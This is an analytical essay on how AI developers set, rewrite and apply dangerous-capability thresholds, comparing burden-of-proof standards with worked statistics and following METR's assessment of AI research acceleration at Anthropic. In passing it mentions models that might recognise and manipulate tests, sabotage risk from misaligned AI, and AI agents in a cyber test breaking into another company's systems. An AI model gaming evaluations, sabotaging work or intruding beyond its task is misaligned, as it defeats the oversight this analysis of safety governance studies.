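But the timing of the change was awkward, because Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old trigger. The old wording also required the potential for harm far beyond COVID-19, so the model would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold. The system card contains no verdict under the old wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rewrite changed the result.

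Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company still held that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. For example, a model might greatly speed up a team that already has its experts, without replacing any of them.

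In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already challenged the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions. They warn that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier may create a false sense of security. If they are right, scarce expertise may be less of a barrier than the new threshold implies.

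The rewrite probably made little difference to the safeguards on Fable 5. Under both versions of the policy, the plan for a model that crosses this threshold is to extend existing protections to more uses, and Anthropic did much of that in June anyway. A formal crossing would have had more effect on what Anthropic had to explain, because it would normally have had to discuss whether it met its own industry-wide recommendation for that threshold. Under that recommendation, even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get round its restrictions, and Anthropic had just admitted that a determined state might well succeed.

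### Do companies move thresholds when their models cross them?

Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic and other leading developers will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically falls short.

The May rewrite is a poor test of the first prediction, because Mowshowitz was writing after it and Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5 harmless. Anthropic's handling of the model fits the second prediction better, since the company added safeguards for a threshold it thought the model had not reached.

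In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. Reaching the threshold would now lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The company had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards. The changelog does not mention any model that had reached the threshold, so Anthropic may have made the correction before any model did.

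There is also evidence against the prediction. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from known weapons was low. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the Anthropic employee who led the drafting of version 3.0. The company took on a real burden for a crossing that may have been harmless. In November 2026, after rewording the automated research threshold twice that year, it announced that the threshold was met. Only this announcement came after the prediction, and few people would call that crossing harmless, so the prediction remains largely untested.

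The same essay contains the best defence of changing thresholds. Its author argues that the people who designed the early policies, including the author, started from abstract ideas about what would make risk low and overestimated how much tests would reveal. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though they do not think the company made unreasonable calls. The author sees this pressure as a reason to soften the consequences of crossing a threshold, but it is equally a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed one.

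This defence works better for the earlier changes than for the one in May. Because the essay appeared in February 2026, it was not written to justify the May rewrite. The wording that Anthropic replaced in May came from the February overhaul that the essay defends, so it was not an early threshold. That overhaul had already removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, which should have left Anthropic under less pressure to avoid declaring a threshold crossed.

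The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes loosen their rules when they have good evidence, but he wants a much higher standard for changes made when a particular event is pending. A change made two weeks before a major release, with a one-line explanation in the changelog, does not meet that standard. Anthropic could have come much closer to meeting it by publishing whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold under both the old wording and the new.

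## Must the developer rule danger out, or wait for evidence of it?

Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave it uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a few pairs of biologists may do surprisingly well, or a model may solve every task a tester can find. The company then needs a rule for handling that uncertainty. Under a cannot-rule-out standard, it treats the threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows otherwise. Under an evidence-of-crossing standard, it treats the threshold as not crossed until the evidence shows that it has been. Under a best-estimate standard, it acts on whichever answer it judges more likely.

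Whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose when evidence is limited, as the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger found in 1986. Evidence about AI models is usually limited, so the outcome can depend on whether the developer must rule danger out or may wait for evidence of it.

### One trial, three answers

Suppose a model crosses a company's threshold if it raises the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. The company recruits 100 novices and gives half of them the model. The success rate is 20% without the model and 32% with it, a measured gain of 12 points.

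With only 50 people in each group, chance could have shifted that figure a lot. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/50 + 0.32 × 0.68/50), or about 8.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, the range of gains reasonably compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −5 to 29 points. The model might therefore give novices no help or enough to put it well over the threshold.

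Each rule compares a different point of that interval with the threshold. The last column shows what happens if the company repeats the trial with 500 people in each group and gets the same success rates.

| Rule | The threshold counts as crossed if | 50 per group: −5 to 29 | 500 per group: 7 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot-rule-out | The upper bound is above 20 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Best estimate | The estimate itself is above 20 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
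| Evidence-of-crossing | The lower bound is above 20 | Not crossed | Not crossed |

If the developer must rule danger out, a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to pay for the larger trial, because that trial rules out a crossing of the risk threshold. About 230 people per group would have been enough to rule it out.

Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, companies benefit from running small tests. Suppose that half of the people with the model succeed, a gain of 30 points. With 50 people per group, the interval runs from about 12 to 48. Its lower bound is below the 20-point threshold, so the company may carry on. Raising the lower bound to 20 with the same success rates would take about 160 people per group, and the company has no commercial reason to recruit them. The best-estimate rule doesn't favour either size of test, but when a model is close to the threshold,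 a small trial makes that rule little better than chance.

Adding people to a trial reduces only the sampling error. If the testers prompt the model badly, a huge trial will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number, and a dangerous model will then pass the cannot-rule-out standard. The interval can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that the company's usual method for benchmark scores can make results on a small test set look more certain than they are. The method resamples a model's attempts at the same problems, so it leaves out much of the variation between problems.

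Decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold rarely come with a numerical range of uncertainty, though METR has estimated one for how much AI speeds up research. The company usually has several different kinds of evidence, and the closest it has to an upper bound is the worst case that a reasonable person could still believe after reading that evidence.

### What each mistake would cost

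The best reason to prefer one rule to another is the cost of getting it wrong. A company can add safeguards to a model that has not crossed the threshold, at a cost of C1, or leave them off a model that has, at a cost of C2. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p × C2. The company should therefore add them when

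p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If needless safeguards would cost $50 million and a missed crossing $950 million, the company should add safeguards once the probability of a crossing exceeds 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. With no other information about the model, the small trial above implies a probability of about 18% that the true gain is over 20 points. At that probability, the expected cost is about $170 million without safeguards and about $40 million with them. After the large trial, the probability falls to about 0.2%, and the company can leave the safeguards off.

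Each of the three rules implies a view about how bad a missed crossing is compared with needless safeguards. On the same reading of the interval, the cannot-rule-out standard requires a company to act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 2.5%, which is right if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as needless safeguards. The best-estimate rule requires action at 50%, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The evidence-of-crossing standard requires action only at 97.5%, which makes sense only if needless safeguards are 39 times as bad as a missed crossing. That is hard to believe when the safeguard is a filter on questions about pathogens and the danger is an epidemic, but easier to believe when the safeguard is a years-long halt to development.

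The two costs also fall on different people. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on the public. If the developer in the example counted only a tenth of that harm, it would put C2 at $95 million and would not add the safeguards until the probability passed 34%. At 18%, it would release the model without them, and the public would be right to object. Who applies the standard therefore matters as well as what the standard is, because both sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do.

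Nobody can calculate p for a real model with much confidence, and a company in a hurry could pick a low figure. The rule is still useful because it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about the stakes.

### Precaution in 2025

Anthropic had the clearest written version of the cannot-rule-out standard. Since October 2024 its policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to do four things to make that case:

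- map the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model;
- run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills";
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from a version without safety training;
- forecast whether further training or better techniques would change the answer before the next round of tests.

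Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It then had to add the safeguards for that threshold and check that the model did not also need the next level of safeguards. This rule was somewhat stricter than the one in the invented trial, because a model just under the threshold would have been treated as if it had crossed it.

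Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold covered models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were filters against misuse and defences against theft of the model. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was adopting it "as a precautionary measure". Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stood in for weapons work. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

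If safeguards required evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, an impression like that would count for very little, because it doesn't show that a novice could build anything. Here it helped sustain doubt about whether the model had crossed, and that doubt was enough for Anthropic to apply the safeguards. Anthropic could still remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

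It is less clear whether Anthropic thought it had any choice. In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which sounds voluntary. But it also described the higher safeguards as required for any model not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold. Anthropic had made the decision easier by starting work on the safeguards after Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. Under the cost rule, even a modest probability of a crossing justified going ahead, because Anthropic had already incurred much of C1.

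OpenAI faced a similar question that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology while conceding that "we do not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The results pointed both ways:

- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models tested but worse than the median expert.
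- On ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, SecureBio found that it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. It failed the 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio chose because o3 usually got them wrong.
- Seven experts who spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests saw substantial potential for it to help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could have set a semi-experienced user back by months.

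OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that although each recent improvement might look minor, a series of them could push a model over the threshold. This is a good argument against waiting for evidence that a model has crossed it. A company that compares each model only with the one before may never see a jump big enough to count as proof, even if the total improvement is large.

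Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommended that other developers copy OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI repeated the classification for GPT-5's reasoning model in August, in almost the same words.

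OpenAI wrote both times that it had "chosen" a precautionary approach. Anthropic's policy required precaution whenever the company could not rule out the danger. OpenAI's framework called for holistic judgment and did not set a standard of proof, so its leaders could choose differently next time without clearly breaking a rule.

Google DeepMind deals with doubt by setting an early-warning alert below the risk threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off this alert in 2025. In the invented trial, the alert might be set at 10 points and the threshold at 20. A measured gain of 12 would then set off the alert and give the company time to prepare. The protection depends on the distance between the alert and the threshold, and on what the company must do after an alert. If an alert leads only to more testing, the company can still wait for evidence of a crossing before it adds the safeguards.

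### Harder calls in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding the cannot-rule-out standard harder to apply. Version 2.2 of its policy was still in force, and one of its thresholds covered a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", but acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

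One of those subjective sources was a survey of Anthropic's staff. They work with the model every day, so asking them is a reasonable way to find out whether it can replace a junior colleague. But they give only their best estimates, and to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic would also need to know how wrong those estimates could be. Staff might be biased, for example, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

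The old rule seemed to require Anthropic either to show that a model had not crossed the threshold or to act as though it had. With Claude Opus 4.6, the company did something in between. A crossing would have required strong security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic denied that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what that case would have. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

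In June, Anthropic in effect applied two standards to Claude Mythos 5. For known weapons, doubt was enough to keep the safeguards on, but its conclusion about novel weapons looks like a best estimate. In November, it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the automated research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That also looks like a best estimate, because a company that had to rule out a crossing could not have reached that conclusion while still uncertain.

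OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent use of the cannot-rule-out standard. On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

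These steps used a lot of computing power and held up work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Doubt about Astra was only part of the reason, because OpenAI was also tightening security after AI agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But OpenAI said it put Astra's workloads under the strictest controls because the model might be Critical.

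Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The company had required less proof to protect the model internally than to formally designate it Critical. This was sensible, because under a standard that required evidence of crossing the threshold, the extra controls could have waited until September, and staff would have kept using a Critical model without them for more than three weeks.

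### What if nothing can be ruled out?

The most serious objection to the cannot-rule-out standard is that it may soon apply to every new model, and would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Once models pass all the tests that used to show they lacked a skill, a developer can no longer rule that skill out. Models may also learn to recognise tests and manipulate them, in which case even a low score would prove little.

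Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, says a company is in the "grey zone" when it has neither a good case that risk is low nor a compelling case that it is high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time there. For known weapons, Anthropic was still in the grey zone even after a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on its own at this stage would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic had warned in a footnote to its May 2025 policy of a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule the risk out.

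One reply is that the standard can still separate models, at least for a while. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it found that Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, had made smaller gains and had not come near it. If every leading model does eventually trigger the standard, the safeguards become normal for leading models. This has roughly happened with the threshold for known weapons, where Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and so no longer needs to settle whether each new model has crossed it. That seems a good result when the safeguard is fairly easy to provide and the danger is very grave.

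The filters sometimes block legitimate science, and the people who build them could be working on something else. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether making Anthropic's models hard to jailbreak on these subjects was worth the effort.

Another reply is that tests saturate because nobody has built harder ones, and under the cannot-rule-out standard, the company that wants to release the model has to build them. If the developer can instead wait for evidence of danger, a saturated test works in its favor, since the test cannot prove that the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this reply, because a new test and expert assessments gave the company an answer within weeks.

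Cybersecurity is an unusually favourable case, though, because testers can safely run a browser attack on their own machines and see whether it works. Nobody can check a biological weapon that way. Anthropic's randomised trial was a serious attempt at a better test, but it didn't settle the question. The objection is therefore much stronger in biology, where a company may have to accept the uncertainty for years.

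The most useful reply is to make the standard of proof depend on what the company would have to do if a threshold were crossed. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against the old policy's higher thresholds, where a crossing could have meant pausing development, perhaps for years. If a company must stop whenever it can't rule out danger, and danger can never be ruled out, it must either stop or find some reason to say that it has ruled the danger out. Under this standard, a small probability of danger can justify filters, monitoring or a published risk analysis, while a long pause would need a higher probability or a greater danger. Companies could write this into their frameworks by setting a lower standard of proof for the first safeguards and a higher one for the most burdensome. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, but hadn't published such a rule beforehand.

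### Did Anthropic's 2026 policy change its standard?

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. That month's rewrite removed the duty, and the July version, 3.4, has no equivalent. Anthropic now considers the automated research threshold met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. In its risk reports, the company must discuss "whether we believe we've crossed" the thresholds, and it promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk".

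The new policy also doesn't require proof that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic can find the automated research threshold met if it expects progress to double and it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling. The threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI applies once a system could plausibly carry out the relevant kind of sabotage. Both definitions set a low standard of proof. The policy specifies no standard for the two weapons thresholds, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go by their best estimate or apply a stricter standard.

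The recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, keep a version of the old burden. Under them, a developer whose models have crossed a threshold "should make a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. This burden applies later than the old one did, because the developer has to make the argument only after accepting that its models have crossed a threshold.

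The rewrite also removed the question Anthropic had found so hard to answer about Opus 4.6. As GovAI explains, the company dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, along with the duty to write a safety case on reaching it, and kept only a much higher threshold for dramatic acceleration. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that the lower threshold was becoming difficult to rule out. That announcement is unlikely to have prompted the new policy, since Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year. Still, Anthropic replaced the old standard just as it was about to become demanding for automated research.

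Karnofsky's defence is that people assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion does not bring unreasonable consequences. Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. A day after its uncertain verdict on Mythos 5.2, it told investors that it had found the automated research threshold met, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. But Anthropic could have softened the consequences without giving up the burden of proof, by keeping the rule that doubt counts as a crossing and attaching a lighter duty to it, such as a published risk analysis or an outside review.

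The change also weakened the position of external evaluators. METR tested Mythos 5 and reported that its tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, which is the kind of doubt the old rule was written for. Version 2.2 told Anthropic to consider outside findings when judging whether it had made its case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still have made that judgment, but they would have had to explain how they could rule out a danger that METR's tests could not. Under the new policy, they could publish METR's caveat, call it consistent with their own view, and go ahead.

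## What happened when METR and Anthropic read the same evidence?

METR learned little from its own tests about how close Anthropic was to automating its research, because the best evidence was inside the company. During 2026 Anthropic showed METR much of that evidence, including unpublished versions of its risk reports. The two organisations nearly agreed on what it meant, but they gave the public different impressions of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for automated research.

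### What has to double

The dispute was about one of the two ways to meet the threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic did not think its models were close to meeting the other, which is replacing its whole research staff. Under Anthropic's policy, an acceleration qualifies only if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. One of the baselines for measuring the doubling is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

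Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. Anthropic's example uses "effective" scale, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a normal year triples each, effective scale grows ninefold. A year at double the rate would have to multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

Researchers' productivity is a different quantity, and it has to rise by much more than a factor of two. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so producing three times as many ideas does not triple the number that work.

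Cotra estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work for algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast as before. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 to about ten times.

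This makes some of Anthropic's figures less informative than they look. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a personal note that some colleagues at METR disagreed with, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly that much of a speedup. METR also treated the polls as very loose evidence.

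Anthropic also tracks progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A score rising twice as fast means that progress is twice as fast only if each point represents the same amount of progress across the whole scale. That depends on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. The index covers mostly tasks with answers that can be graded, and much research can't be graded this way.

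### The February report

In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but didn't think the report's evidence was enough to establish it. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to rely on that evidence alone.

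METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from after Opus 4.6's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in any key domain, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative when it summarised the results.

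That is a small mistake, but one answer matters more in a small sample. If a negative answer meant the model lacked some ability, as seems likely, the error also favoured Anthropic's conclusion. METR had seen additional unpublished material, and a reader of the public report might have been unable to notice the problem.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote a second version of its review that anticipated the changes. But METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reaches the same overall verdict, that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR's review exposed an error but gave Anthropic no reason to change its view of the risk, because METR shared that view.

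METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. By August, that possibility was the main issue.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The report covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the technology blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that staff merged into the company's production codebases, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

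In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa and Zinner both report that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version.

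The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had a reason to think the real figure was lower. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might just as easily imagine 1.3 as 1.97, and wouldn't learn that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

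In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

Most people on the two teams therefore had the same best estimate. In the public version of its report, Anthropic gave the answer it thought more likely, while METR told readers that the other answer was still a serious possibility. That possibility would have mattered a great deal under Anthropic's old cannot-rule-out standard, because it would have been very hard to reconcile "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" with a claim to have ruled out a crossing.

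### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR did this review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It published the results the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly six months of one person's work. The researchers held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

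The researchers did not try Anthropic's unreleased models and had not asked to, but they saw benchmark scores for them and the dates when models became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can start speeding up research inside a company long before it is released, or without ever being released.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised METR. Part of the evidence was the AECI index, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

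That interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, which made a noticeable difference. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With public models alone, Mowshowitz thinks, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos models and then carried on at the old pace. He thinks the newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely.

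Other choices in METR's analysis, including what it assumed about the difficulty of the tasks, changed the estimate more, giving a range from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

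The baseline could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was, because Anthropic may have had a fairly slow period before late 2025. To avoid this, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI was contributing much. METR's index figure instead uses the general trend from March 2024 to October 2025, so the ratio under the policy's baseline could be somewhat lower than 1.9.

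Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and cites one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes the estimate harder to dismiss as what the evaluators wanted to find, though it doesn't make the estimate right.

### Did the acceleration cross the threshold?

The three decision rules from the trial of novices lead to different conclusions when applied to METR's numbers and a threshold of 2. The second row of the table uses the values that METR said would not surprise it, not a formal confidence interval.

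| Evidence | Low | Central | High | Cannot-rule-out | Best estimate | Evidence-of-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| METR's overall judgment | 1.3 | About 2 | 3 | Crossed | Too close to call | Not crossed |

The best-estimate rule works badly here. The interval for the index is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a slightly different set of models could reverse the answer.

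If 1.9 is the midpoint of the uncertainty, the interval implies a chance of about 40% that the true ratio is above 2, which would be a crossing. Fitting a symmetrical curve on a logarithmic scale to the two ends of the interval gives about 56%. These figures ignore the uncertainty about which analysis is right, but they show that the question was close. Even at 40%, a company following the cost rule would take precautions unless needless ones would do more than two-thirds as much harm as a missed crossing.

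None of this shows that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. METR's index included models from after mid-July, when the August report's coverage ended. Its finding about the July models has separate support in the private report's figures.

The policy's condition about the cause of the acceleration was easier to meet. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. Its guess, with substantial uncertainty, was about 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

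Anthropic gave a similar account in August. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI had been "a key factor" in keeping progress fast since then. One researcher gave METR an example of how AI might do this. Trying out an idea used to take a day or two of work, so staff skipped some experiments. With help from AI, they now tested many more ideas.

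Under the policy, it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so METR's guess would be enough even if the true share were well below 80%. A stricter rule might require AI to double the pace by itself. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate, it would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate, which would not have met the stricter rule.

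METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The main remaining question was how large the speed-up was. Whether Anthropic had to declare the threshold met depended on how it handled the uncertainty about that number.

### Agreement for a different reason

Two weeks before it published these findings, METR had reviewed another section of the August report, on the risk that misaligned AI systems might sabotage important work. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight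 to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reason the risk is low affects how long the conclusion will last. A more capable model may still be safe if good safeguards keep the risk low, but if the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the conclusion becomes weaker with every improvement. METR was about to report that Anthropic's improvements were coming about twice as fast as before.

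### Anthropic's reply and its redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X to METR's assessment. According to Brinsa, McCandlish reported reaching many of the same conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

The reply did not dispute METR's reading, and after 11 weeks of shared data there was apparently little left to disagree about. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which limited what outsiders could check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but not the missing evidence itself.

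Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

There is a safety argument for the redactions as well as a commercial one. If the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast to control, a detailed public account of how one company speeds up its research could make the problem worse. That is a reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a government. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more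 than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public numbers. METR's description is more guarded. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. The redactions therefore probably don't conceal a single number that would settle the question. But they do prevent other specialists from interpreting the evidence themselves, which is a serious loss when those who have seen it are unsure.

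The news agency AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That fairly reflects METR's central estimate, but it leaves out that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and that the speed-up could plausibly be as low as a factor of 1.3.

### What changed in November

Anthropic's public position changed quickly that autumn, mostly in documents for investors. In its original share prospectus of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had failed to notice one in time before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that filing, Anthropic was also considering a policy change to preserve human control over AI development.

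METR published its two documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met.

The dates do not show that METR forced the change. Anthropic had written "may imminently meet" before METR published anything. But METR had finished its work at the company by 29 October, and Anthropic had the right to redact the results before publication, so Anthropic probably knew the main findings before it changed its filing. METR may have influenced the decision, or both organisations may have been responding to the same data.

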